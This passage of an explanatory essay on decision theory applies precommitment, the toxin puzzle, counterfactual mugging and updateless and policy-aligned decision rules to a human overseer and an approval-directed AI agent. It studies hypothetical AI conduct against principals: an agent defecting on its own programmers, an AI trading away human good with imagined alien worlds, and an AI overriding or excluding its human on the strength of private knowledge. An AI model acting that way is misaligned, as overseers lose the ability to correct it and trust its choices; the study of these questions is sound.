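So far, the example has included no new information in summer. Suppose now that, with probability q, the new system turns out by summer to be useless, so the benefit falls from 10 to 0. Completing the move would then be worth −1 + ½(−6) = −4 by the spring standard, while stopping would be worth −1.

If the rule binds the agent whatever happens, the plan is worth 1 − 5q in spring. If the rule lets Hugh stop only if the system proves useless, the plan is worth 1 − 2q. With a 10% chance of failure, the plan is worth 0.5 under the rigid rule and 0.8 under the rule with an exit. If the chance of failure is above one in five, Hugh would do better not to start than to start under the rigid rule, even if the rule itself costs nothing.

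A penalty between 1 and 6 also leaves Hugh a way out, because he goes ahead if the system works, and stops and takes the penalty if it doesn't. With a penalty just above 1 and the same 10% chance of failure, the plan is worth about 0.75. That is slightly less than under the rule with an exit, but nobody has to decide whether conditions have really changed, as someone must under that rule. If Hugh makes that decision in summer, he has a motive to find that they have, because he already wants to stop. An overseer who honours earlier approvals faces the same temptation.

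The forecasting overseer can still stop the plan later, and this option can be valuable when good news is possible. If the benefit turned out to be 20, Hugh would approve the move in summer, when he would value it at −6 + ½(20) = +4, and the whole plan would be worth 6 by the spring standard. A chance of more than one in seven that the benefit will be 20 would justify step one, even if he is sure to refuse the move otherwise. A naive overseer can stop too, but he also stops in cases where he had planned to continue.

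Strotz uses this kind of uncertainty to explain why people don't precommit more often. They know that their tastes and opportunities may change, and they will give something up to keep their options open. McClennen adds that precommitment uses up resources and takes away freedom. Ulysses can't defend himself if the crew mutinies while he is tied to the mast. For someone supervising an AI agent, the loss of freedom may matter more than the resources used, because stopping a plan midway is also how they deal with dangers that nobody listed at the start.

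It can also be hard to find a suitable device. Andreou, drawing on her work on procrastination, argues that people who sincerely want to bind themselves may keep putting off arranging it. Hugh could easily do this. In spring, starting the same plan in summer instead would be worth ½(−1 − 6 + 10) = 1.5 to him, more than the 1 it is worth if he starts at once. So he postpones it, and in summer he has the same reason to postpone it again. Strotz noticed that people often resolve to begin saving next month or to give up smoking after the weekend. Hugh might well sign an offer to bind him from next season onward, which would suit him better than an offer to bind him today.

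### Whether it can be rational to follow through

Strotz and McClennen disagree about the resolute overseer. Strotz held that if a plan is no longer the best one, it is "not rational" to obey it just because it once was. On his view, a rational Hugh predicts or prevents his summer refusal. If he does neither, he should refuse step two when it comes due, since the 1 is gone either way.

McClennen traces this view to an assumption he calls separability. Under separability, someone partway through a plan should choose just as they would if they faced the remaining options afresh. Hugh would decline if a stranger offered him a benefit of 10 in autumn in exchange for 6 in summer, so separability requires him to decline the same trade when he is halfway through the replacement.

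McClennen attacks this assumption with an argument his opponents already use. Economists reject naive choice because naive people do worse than sophisticated ones, and sometimes accept a series of trades that is sure to lose them money. But sophisticated people also do worse than resolute ones, because they must pay someone to do what a resolute person does for free. If separability were a requirement of rationality, a fully rational person would do worse than people with "a special sort" of irrationality. McClennen thinks this is a good reason to drop the requirement.

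McClennen's critics can reply that a way of choosing may be useful without being rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story by Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless he opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He begs the robber to kill the children, and threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was sensible, but what Moe did under its influence was not. Perhaps resoluteness is likewise a useful condition that leads people to do irrational things. For McClennen, the difference is that a resolute Hugh, unlike the drugged Moe, can explain why he follows through. He understands what people gain by keeping to their plans, and he acts for that reason.

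A more practical objection is that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, so those who try to be resolute end up behaving like naive choosers. McClennen discusses this in *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book on dynamic choice. If the objection is right, Hugh would approve step one because he trusts his resolve, and then lose the 1. An approval-directed agent changes the problem somewhat, because engineers can build it to finish what Hugh approved in spring, but it is then following a binding rule. The objection still applies in full if the plan depends on Hugh's own summer rating.

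McClennen defends sticking to a plan only when the earlier and later selves cooperate, without the earlier one tyrannising the later. According to Lotito, he requires that both selves do better by sticking to it. Hugh's plan fails this condition if the alternative is never starting, because by his summer standard completing the move is worth −1 and never starting is worth 0. The plan meets the condition only if he would otherwise have paid to bind himself. The move would then happen either way, and both the spring and summer overseers would rather the company kept the fee. So McClennen's argument is weakest when no binding device exists, which is when Hugh most needs resolve.

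The condition is easier to meet over a long series of plans. Suppose the company begins a replacement like this in a different department every season, and finishes them all. Once the series is underway, each season's overseer pays 1 to start one replacement and 6 to continue another, and receives 10 from a third. Every overseer gains 3 compared with a company that replaces nothing. Each could gain more that season by taking the 10 and refusing to pay. Andreou calls this a prisoner's dilemma between a person's selves at different times. All the selves would rather everyone contributed than no one did, but each would rather let the others contribute.

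Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, supports finishing even a single plan, on different grounds. He thinks rational planners should care how they will see the matter when the plan is over, and should usually avoid changes they will regret. In autumn Hugh will be glad if he went ahead, since he will have the benefit of 10, and will regret it if he stopped. Bratman allows exceptions, because regret can be misguided. In later work he suggests that a rational person may be under pressure to change their present preference. If Hugh changed his, he would no longer be acting against his own judgement by going ahead. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) appeals to a person's ability to govern themselves over time, and supports only a "modest plan conservatism".

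McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier go further and hold that a person should follow through even in the toxin puzzle, in which someone earns money by intending to drink a mild poison and gains nothing by drinking it. Many people find that conclusion absurd and doubt the theory because of it.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resisting temptation requires a plan or resolve. They observe that one more second of surfing the web won't stop anyone from finishing a memo, but enough of those seconds will. A rational person must stop in time to finish, and can do so by sometimes passing up what would be best at that moment, even if they never planned to stop at a particular point. This account suits an overseer who rates thousands of tiny steps, none of which matters much on its own. It helps Hugh less, because his single refusal in summer ends the plan.

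Andreou's position in the encyclopedia is narrower than McClennen's and seems easier to defend. She thinks rationality requires a presumption in favour of earlier intentions only when a person needs it to avoid defeating their own ends. Starting the replacement and then refusing to finish it looks clearly self-defeating, since Hugh spends 1 and gets nothing. He could avoid that by finishing or by never starting, so her principle alone doesn't require him to replace the system.

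It is also unclear whose judgement should count. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the income from an estate, and every year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Each might set up a trust that his successors can't undo, or favour the brothers he likes while he still can. Strotz saw no general way to decide which brother's wishes should prevail. For practical purposes, though, he trusted people to divide their resources well between future dates if none of those dates was close and they knew the relevant facts. By that standard Hugh's spring judgement is the better one, because summer and autumn both lie ahead and he weighs them evenly. But once a different person takes over the ratings, the company also has to decide whether Hugh had the authority to bind a successor.

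### When to reopen an approved plan

Even McClennen's resolute person continues with a plan only if events have gone as they expected, and they may reconsider when they learn something new about the outcomes. McClennen also accepts that the case for resolve is weaker for people who doubt their ability to choose rationally. An overseer who suspects he approved the plan in haste has some reason to look at it again, even if nothing has happened since.

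But neither people nor machines can weigh every piece of news in full. In the 1980s Bratman and two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, designed an architecture for artificial agents that addresses this. The agent stores its intentions as plans and, by default, ignores options that conflict with them. A separate part of the program, the filter override, can make the agent consider such an option anyway. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, asks what should trigger the override.

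He distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising it. Reconsidering only reopens the question, while revising means changing the plan and everything that depends on it, such as a hotel booking. For example, someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical may reconsider when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington on the same weekend, and still go to New York.

Checking whether to reopen a question has to take less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. The check will therefore sometimes give the wrong answer. If it always matched the result of deliberation, the agent would not need to deliberate. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. The agent doesn't have to work out the option's overall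 value first.

An approval-directed agent could use a similar check. After Hugh approves the replacement in spring, the agent would carry on without predicting his rating of every alternative, and would return to him only if, say, a test failed or the price went above his highest estimate. But the choice of trigger matters. In summer, leaving things as they are saves 6 at once, which is large and easy to see, so a check triggered by immediate savings would reopen the plan just when Hugh is inclined to abandon it.

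Cariani's agents avoid reconsidering because thinking takes time and computing power. If it took neither, they could compare all their options at every moment. Hugh has a further reason to leave a plan alone that faster computers would not remove, because careful deliberation in summer still gives him −6 + ½(10) = −1. For his plan, the check should respond to events he had not allowed for in spring, not to losses he had already accepted. If the agent runs the check, it also decides when Hugh gets to reconsider, and he might be unable to stop the plan if the check misses a danger. He could guard against that by keeping the right to reopen the plan himself at any time, subject to a penalty.

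## Cases where approval in advance and approval afterwards differ

Hugh refused to finish replacing the computer system because the cost mattered more to him once it was close. But an overseer can also turn against the last step of a plan when his values haven't changed and all his forecasts have come true. This can happen when he benefits from someone else acting on a prediction that he will take that step. Once he has the benefit, taking the step would only leave him worse off.

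In the cases below, Hugh gives a dollar the same weight on every date. His approval in advance is his rating of the last step before the key event, and his approval afterwards is his rating of the same step after the event.

### The toxin and the ride to town

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers a million dollars for an intention. The toxin makes anyone who drinks it painfully ill for a day but does no lasting harm. Suppose Hugh accepts the offer, and that he would pay $10,000 to avoid such a day. The steps are:

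1. At midnight, a brain scanner checks whether Hugh intends to drink the toxin the next afternoon.
2. By ten in the morning, he has the million if he had the intention.
3. In the afternoon, he drinks the toxin or leaves it.

Before midnight, a plan that ends in drinking the toxin is worth $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $990,000. A plan that ends in leaving it alone is worth $0, because the scanner will detect that plan. By the afternoon, drinking is worth −$10,000 and not drinking is worth $0, whether or not the money came.

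Hugh can't form the intention now and plan to drop it after midnight, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out binding promises, penalties and hypnosis. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, any more than they can believe whatever they like. An intention rests on reasons for the act, and the money gives Hugh a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a superstitious person might form the intention quite easily if they feared a jinx on people who take the money and skip the toxin.

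Forecasting accurately doesn't help Hugh here. He foresees that in the afternoon he will value drinking at −$10,000, so he never intends to drink and gets nothing. This leaves him $990,000 worse off than someone who could count on himself to drink.

The scanner doesn't have to be perfect. Wapner (2024) considers a fallible lie detector and reports estimates that real ones recognise both truths and lies about 70–80% of the time. At 70%, someone who sincerely says he will drink gets the money 70% of the time, compared with 30% for someone who lies. The sincere drinker is better off on average by 0.4 × 1,000,000 − 10,000 = $390,000. He loses that advantage only if the detector's accuracy falls to 50.5%, barely better than guessing.

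In an example from Parfit (1984), a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, payable on arrival. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, so he knows that once he was home he would break his promise to pay. He can't lie convincingly, so the driver sees this too, and the man spends the night in the desert. Parfit says the man can't simply decide to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do something he knows he won't do.

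The version in LessWrong's *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* raises the stakes. The traveller is dying of thirst, the driver is an expert at reading faces, and the price is $100 from a cash machine in town. If Hugh is the traveller and values his life at a million dollars, the steps are:

1. The driver reads Hugh's face and works out whether he will pay.
2. The driver takes him to town if the answer is yes.
3. In town, Hugh pays or walks away.

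In the desert, Hugh values a plan that ends in paying at $999,900 and one that ends in walking away at $0. In town, he values paying at −$100. Another article, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, points out that the same problem arises when the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. Suppose the driver picks up 60% of the people who would pay and 50% of those who wouldn't. Being someone who pays is then worth 0.6 × $999,900 = $599,940, and being someone who doesn't is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000.

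### Paying after a losing toss

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a stranger case, in which the person who pays never receives the benefit at all. Omega is a completely honest being that can predict what anyone would do. Suppose it deals with Arthur, who looks after Hugh's money:

1. Omega tosses a fair coin.
2. If the coin lands heads, Omega predicts whether Arthur would have paid $100 on tails. If so, it gives him $10,000.
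3. If the coin lands tails, Omega explains all this and asks Arthur for $100.
4. Arthur pays or refuses.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth 0. Omega will never come back, and nothing else depends on what Arthur does.

Arthur first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so nobody asks Hugh before the toss. Hugh's approval in advance is therefore the rating he would have given if someone had described the game to him beforehand. Nesov designed the game this way because, with notice, Hugh could have precommitted, for example by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if Arthur refused. Nesov also asks readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of a "many worlds" universe, so that Hugh can't console himself that another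 Hugh collected the $10,000.

The case still fits the definition of dynamic inconsistency. Before the toss, Hugh would have said yes if asked whether Arthur should still pay if the coin landed tails. When it does land tails, he refuses, even though he had allowed for that result.

### When the costly step is best in advance

One condition covers all three cases. Let B be the benefit and c the cost of the last step. Let p be the chance of getting the benefit for an agent whose policy is to take that step, and q the chance for an agent whose policy is to refuse. Let s be the chance that the first agent will actually have to take the step. A policy of taking it is worth pB − sc, and a policy of refusing is worth qB, so taking the step is best in advance when

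(p − q)B > sc

Once the event is over, the step is worth −c, whatever the other numbers were. With perfect prediction, the cases look like this:

| Case | B | c | p | q | s | Advantage in advance | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| Ride to town | $1,000,000 | $100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $999,900 | −$100 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $10,000 | $100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | $4,950 | −$100 |

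In the mugging, paying can be the better policy in advance even if the coin is biased or Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If heads has probability h and Omega predicts perfectly, paying is better when 10,000h > 100(1 − h), which holds for any h above 1/101. If the coin is fair but Omega misjudges one agent in ten, it rewards 90% of payers and 10% of refusers on heads, so payers are better off by an average of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10,000 − 50 = $3,950. With a fair coin, paying is better as long as the reward rate for payers is more than one percentage point above the rate for refusers.

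### Rescued in this world, or rewarded in another

A traveller who pays $100 in town can look back on the exchange as a bargain, because he both paid and survived. After tails, Hugh has only the payment to look back on, because he could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

*MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* records a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy. Joe Carlsmith asked for a case that separates two ways of evaluating policies, one using everything the agent now knows and the other using only its earlier beliefs. Abram Demski answered with counterfactual mugging. The case of the traveller in town doesn't separate the two, because Hugh can still reason that a policy of not paying would have left him in the desert, even though he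 knows he has been rescued. In counterfactual mugging, he can't reason this way once the coin has landed tails, since no policy would have earned him anything on tails. To favour paying, he has to keep giving heads a weight of one half when he knows that it didn't happen.

All three cases break the last of the four conditions under which the steps a coherent overseer approves make up the best plan, which is that a choice affects only what comes after it. In the desert case, Hugh's chance of reaching town depends on what he would do once there, so he can't keep the $100 without risking the rescue. In the mugging case, the coin lands tails half the time whatever the choice, but refusing to pay on tails raises the value of the tails branch from −$100 to 0 and lowers that of the heads branch from $10,000 to 0.

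The driver and Omega respond to facts about Hugh or Arthur that are already in place. The same facts later produce the choice, so no backward causation is involved.

The company's supplier can create the same problem. Suppose the supplier gives the usual 70% chance of the low price only to customers who would also have paid the high one, and charges everyone else the high price. Moving to the new system at either price is then worth 61 in advance, as before. A plan to move only at the low price is worth −10, because Hugh would always be charged the high price and would restore the old part. But if the supplier charges the high price, Hugh rates moving at −30 and restoring the old part at −10, so he restores it. He foresees this in spring and never starts, which leaves him with 0 instead of 61.

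### When the coin is a digit of pi

In a follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega looks up the digit, finds that it is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. Someone who doesn't know the digit, and thinks odd and even equally likely, calculates the same expected value of $4,950 as before.

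It is harder to say what was uncertain. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit could only ever have been 8, and only people who hadn't worked it out were unsure. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much here because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a perfect reasoner would never have been in doubt. Yet people do reason under this kind of doubt. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians comfortably consider whether the twin prime conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction.

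The 10,001st digit is 5, so Omega has to find out what Arthur would do if it were even. If Omega simply runs Arthur's program, Arthur computes the digit, finds that it is odd and never gets to the even case. So Nesov has Omega replace the part of the program that computes the digit with a false answer and see what the rest does.

One commenter objected that this has no objective result. For example, what Arthur would do if 1 were even depends on how Omega performs the surgery, and an agent that knew the method could rewrite itself to win the reward. Nesov replied that a fact about a distant digit enters a program at one place, which Omega can find, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything. He thought surgery on the second fact would be harder but still possible in principle. The commenter proposed that Omega instead consider what Arthur would do if *told* that the digit was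 even, which has a definite answer because Omega can run the program with that input.

The discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) also raised the question of how Omega came to pick this digit. If a coin decided whether Omega would ask for money on odd digits or on even ones, there is a real chance event to reason about, and the puzzle becomes the ordinary one again. If Omega picked the digit because it already knew the answer, the game may just be a way to take Arthur's money.

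The digit example is also relevant to a weak overseer with a strong agent. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which builds partly on Christiano's ideas, compares an agent that can't compute the digit with one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1. It seems that the weak agent should pay and the strong one should refuse. But if the weak agent had to write the strong one, it would write one that pays.

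Hugh and Arthur could be such a pair. Hugh, who can't compute the digit, rates paying at $4,950. Arthur may know the digit from the moment it starts running, in which case it was never unsure. "In advance" can then only mean before Hugh knew the digit, and Hugh may learn it as soon as he asks Arthur to help with his ratings. The workshop notes suggest that Arthur should inherit a "logical prior" from its makers, meaning the odds they gave to mathematical facts they couldn't calculate. Arthur would use these odds when Omega asks for money, but would still calculate the digit if someone offered a plain bet on it.

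### Whether anyone can predict like this

An obvious objection to paying is that nobody will ever meet Omega. A comment on Nesov's original post strengthens this objection by introducing No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to exactly those who would have refused Omega. Let x be the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is best in advance only if 4,950(1 − x) > 10,000x, so x must be below about 33%. (Another commenter got 9/29, or 31%, from figures that imply a payment of $1,000.) Defenders of paying replied that the puzzle stipulates that the being is Omega, and that beings that do the opposite of No-mega are just as likely.

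The exchange does show that the value of a policy depends on which predictors an agent is likely to meet. This makes the supplier above a doubtful example. Real firms often save their discounts for customers who would otherwise not buy, so they reward people who are unwilling to pay the high price. A realistic counterpart to Omega needs a motive for rewarding people who are willing to pay.

With promises, the driver's motive is to get the $100. People make such bargains all the time, but usually a court, a reputation or the prospect of future business gives them a reason to pay afterwards too, so the two ratings agree. The ratings differ when a promise is unenforceable and the parties will never meet again.

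Refusing to give in to threats can be the better policy in advance, even when giving in is better once a threat has been made. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine a researcher who has a trading agent's source code and can predict the agent perfectly. She has written a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent sends her $100 million within a day. She releases it only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying loses less than refusing, so an agent that decides at that point will pay. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing never gets the threat. Even if she misjudges one agent in ten, refusing costs 0.1 × 150 = $15 million on average, while paying costs 0.9 × 100 = $90 million. Kavka had already made points about deterrence similar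 to those of the toxin puzzle, since someone may gain by intending to retaliate but gain nothing by retaliating.

Insurance resembles counterfactual mugging if people pay after the loss. Suppose a storm will ruin one of two farms, and each farmer will help the other only if he believes the other would have helped him. The farmer whose farm is spared pays and gets nothing in return in the season that actually happened. Commercial insurers avoid this problem by collecting premiums before any loss occurs.

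A commenter on Nesov's post describes a similar case between neighbours. A lottery has two tickets left, one of which must win $10,000, and a friend buys you one for $100 while you are out. It loses, and he asks you to repay him. Most people would probably do so. But others pointed out that he may do you more favours in future, and that he might have given the prize even to someone unwilling to repay him.

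Keeping a secret is a better example because the other person only has to be good at guessing. In a game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that it is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating what he believes. If Alice never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents. If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing on those, but she loses a dollar on each High card because Bob knows that any hidden card is High. Her average loss is then 50 cents. Before the draw, Alice therefore does best by planning to hide every card, but once she holds a Low card, she would save 25 cents by showing it.

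*Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Officials who "neither confirm nor deny" every report are in Alice's position. They give up easy denials of false rumours so that their silence about true ones reveals nothing.

AI agents may face such situations more often than people do, because other parties can hold copies of their programs. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent could end up in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers. In their version, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whichever move the programmers make. But if the programmers predict the agent's move with 90% accuracy and copy the move they expect, cooperating has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting has an expected value of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1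 = 1.2.

Open-source game theory studies programs that read each other's code before they act. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and FairBot, which reasons about what its opponent will do and doesn't need a copy. Two CliqueBots cooperate even if they meet only once, as do two FairBots. But reading each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation. A result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) implies that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither side gains by changing its program alone.

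Reading code has also proved hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing the opponent's program was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. Language models may be better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that parsed the other side's code and adapted to it. But each side could read only the other's submitted program, which is much easier to inspect than the model that wrote it.

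Arthur's program contains no policy on drivers or blackmailers, only an instruction to do whatever Hugh would rate highest, so someone reading it would have to predict Hugh in order to predict Arthur. Arthur contains a system that predicts Hugh's ratings, and anyone with a working copy of Arthur could use it to find out what Hugh will approve when the time comes. If Hugh rates each step only by its later effects, they will learn that Arthur won't pay the driver and will pay the blackmailer.

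## The view that whole policies should be approved in advance

Arthur would pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer if Hugh had approved a complete policy before meeting either of them and Arthur followed it whatever Hugh later preferred. The same arrangement would help with the supplier who offers the low price only to customers willing to pay the high one, because Arthur would move to the new system at either price.

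The theory behind this view is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced on the forum LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Most agents drop every possibility that their evidence rules out, then pick the best action for the ones that remain. An updateless agent instead picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, the beliefs it held before seeing the evidence. It uses the evidence only to determine which part of the policy applies.

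### How an updateless agent decides

Dai describes the agent as a program, S. It takes an input X, which contains everything it has seen and remembers, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S at certain points. If a predictor in that world also runs S, or another program that always gives the same results, it gets the same output for X that S returns. So for each possible output, S estimates how the whole world would run if it returned that output for X, and it chooses the one with the highest expected utility. It pays in counterfactual mugging because it still gives heads its original weight.

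To compare possible outputs, S must estimate what would follow from each, including ones it may never return. Dai assigns this estimate to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but treats how the subroutine works as an open problem, which leaves a large gap in his account.

An updateless agent still responds to new evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the agent states the probability of red before each draw, with a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy in advance is to state the share of red balls left in the urn, which is 1/2 for the first draw and 4/9 for the second if the first ball was red. An agent that updated in the usual way would give the same answers. The two agents act differently when something in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another.

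*Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, describes an agent that acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. Unlike precommitment, this doesn't require the agent to think of each commitment beforehand. Hugh doesn't need to sign anything about Omega in spring, because Arthur can work out later what Hugh would have signed. A comment on Dai's post suggests a similar rule, in which an AI imagines its maker had time to fill a giant table with the best response to every input, then looks up the entry for the input it received. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers "cooperating with your past self" as a friendlier description for people who find the theory's advice absurd.

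Game theorists usually reject policies of this kind. Suppose Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. If he believes her, he won't steal, and she loses nothing by making the threat. But the standard condition, subgame perfection, requires every part of a plan to still be worth carrying out when the time comes. Alice's plan fails because once Bob has stolen, revenge would only leave her worse off. Updateless decision theory doesn't include this condition, and under it the threat is justified if Bob is unlikely enough to steal from people who carry out their threats. If Hugh approved such a policy and Bob stole anyway, Arthur would have to go after him.

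Judging in advance can also favour refusing to pay. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, gives an example in *UDT1.01* (2024), the first in a series of posts on making the theory computable. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. Omega sends the owner a letter only if either the house has termites or the owner will respond by sending Omega $100, but not both. Owners who treat their payment as evidence will want to pay, because people who get the letter and pay turn out to have no termites. But an owner with a policy of paying gets the letter 99% of the time and loses an average of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = $199, while an owner with a policy of refusing gets it only when there are termites and loses an average of $100.

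### One response at a time, or all of them together

Dai later improved the theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. In version 1.0, an agent that receives input x returns the output y that maximises

Σ_E M(x, y, E) · U(E)

Here E is a complete history of how things might go, U(E) is its utility, and M(x, y, E) is the probability of that history if the agent were to return y for x. In version 1.1, the agent looks for the function f, from inputs to outputs, that maximises

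Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

and then returns f(x). Put plainly, an agent using version 1.0 picks the best thing to do here, judged by its original beliefs. Under version 1.1, it picks the best complete set of instructions and does what they prescribe here.

In an example on LessWrong's page, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to take $20 whichever way the coin lands. But under version 1.0 the agent chooses only for the side it saw, and has to guess what it would have chosen on the other. If it thinks it would have taken $10 with probability p, and treats that choice as independent of this one, then taking $10 is worth 10p and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − p). It therefore takes the $10 whenever p is above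 two thirds. It may take $10 on both sides of the coin, each time because it expects that it would have taken $10 on the other. Under version 1.1, the agent compares whole policies and takes the $20.

Dai had assumed that making a good choice in each situation would produce the best policy, because version 1.0 already accounts for the links between choices. He then found an apparent counterexample and published the correction in 2010. An overseer can easily make the same mistake. If Hugh goes through the possible situations one at a time in spring and approves a response to each, he is rating early enough, but the responses may still work badly together.

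### Judging by the human's beliefs

Dai's agent judges by its own earlier beliefs. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski proposes that an AI judge by a human's beliefs instead. He claims that a value learner, an AI that combines a person's utility function with its own beliefs, could know exactly what the person wants, pursue it, and still not be perfectly aligned with that person.

For a perfectly rational human, Demski writes the rule as

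R(e) = argmax_a Σ_s P_H(s | R(e) = a) · U_H(s)

Here e is the robot's epistemic state, meaning everything it knows and believes at that moment, and R(e) is the action it takes in that state. P_H and U_H are the human's probabilities and utilities, and s ranges over all the complete ways the world could be. Argmax picks the action a that makes the sum largest. In effect, the robot takes the action a for which the human would most like to learn that "the robot does a whenever it is in state e" is true. A value learner uses the same formula with its own probabilities, P_R, in place of P_H.

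Demski's robot avoids conflict with its human by acting on the human's beliefs, much as an updateless agent in Dai's theory avoids conflict with its earlier self by acting on that self's beliefs. Demski's formula picks one action for one state, as version 1.0 of Dai's theory does, and Demski mostly sets aside the difference between the versions. To avoid the coin problem, an agent would have to choose the whole function R at once.

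Demski first called the proposal "policy approval". He worried that this sounded too much like "approval-directed agent", which he says means something different, and Dai suggested the present name. The post doesn't explain the difference in detail, but the formula suggests one. The Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts knows what has happened, whereas P_H is what the human believes without knowing what the robot has learned.

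Demski also hopes to avoid a difficulty with learning values, which is that people's choices depend on their probabilities and utilities only in combination. Hugh might be willing to pay up to 5 for flood protection because he thinks a flood has a 1% chance and protection would save 500, or because he thinks it has a 10% chance and protection would save 50. If in the second case he also cares a tenth as much about everything else that could happen in a flood, none of his choices will show which description is true. Demski calls the switch from one description to the other "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation", after two theorists who studied it. A value learner has to separate Hugh's beliefs from his preferences to discard the beliefs, whereas a policy-aligned agent can leave them combined.

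### Where human and AI would act differently

In one of Demski's examples, an AI starts with the first million digits of pi in its database, while the person it helps knows at most a hundred. If Omega plays counterfactual mugging with the AI using a digit that only the AI knows, the AI refuses to pay, even if it reasons updatelessly, although the person would have wanted it to pay. If Omega approaches the person instead, the AI may try to stop them from playing.

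It might help if the AI started out knowing less, but it can also know too little. Its programmers might give it the Solomonoff prior, which assigns some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to worlds with shorter programs. Some strange world might then count for more than the real one. Demski imagines that its inhabitants offer to promote human values there if the AI promotes alien values elsewhere, including on Earth. An AI that gave their world ten times the weight of Earth would sacrifice 9 units of human good here for 1 unit there. Demski doesn't think this exact deal is likely, but he finds it quite plausible that some odd world would outweigh ours and that the AI would make a similar deal with its inhabitants. A policy-aligned AI would accept such a deal only if humans would.

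Whose beliefs the AI uses can matter even when the supplier's price doesn't depend on the customer's policy. In that case, the company's plan to shut off the old part and move only at the low price is worth 100p − 10(1 − p), where p is the chance of the low price. If the AI puts p at 70%, it values the plan at 67, but if Hugh puts p at 5%, he values it at −4.5 and would rather never start. When there is no time to settle the disagreement, a value learner goes ahead because it expects the result to please Hugh, while a policy-aligned agent leaves the system alone. Demski concedes that a good value learner might have arranged to consult people long before this point, since people want a say in big decisions.

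Demski added another case in the comments, for readers who would refuse Omega in any event. Omega puts either $10 or $1,000 in a box, and the AI can press a button to take all of the money or half. Omega puts in $1,000 only if it predicts that the AI will take half. A policy of taking half therefore earns $500, and a policy of taking everything earns $10. But Omega's method is simple enough that the AI's database already contains a proof of exactly what Omega does. The AI knows how much is in the box before it decides, has no reason to leave half of it, and ends up with $10. A human without that proof can still see that taking half pays better. (Demski wrote that a policy-aligned AI might well take "all the money". A reader asked whether he meant half, which is what the example needs.)

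One reply was that a proof of what Omega does must also settle what the AI does, leaving the AI nothing to decide. Demski answered that the AI might not recognise this, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The AI could then know the prediction without knowing its own choice, and would treat the two as unrelated.

### Whether an AI should use what it knows

One commenter thought the pi example looked like an argument for the value learner. If the AI knows that Omega will only take money, the commenter argued, it should keep its human out of the game. And if it knows the winning lottery numbers, it should buy the ticket, even when it has no chance to explain. In both cases, the human would object only because they don't know what the AI knows.

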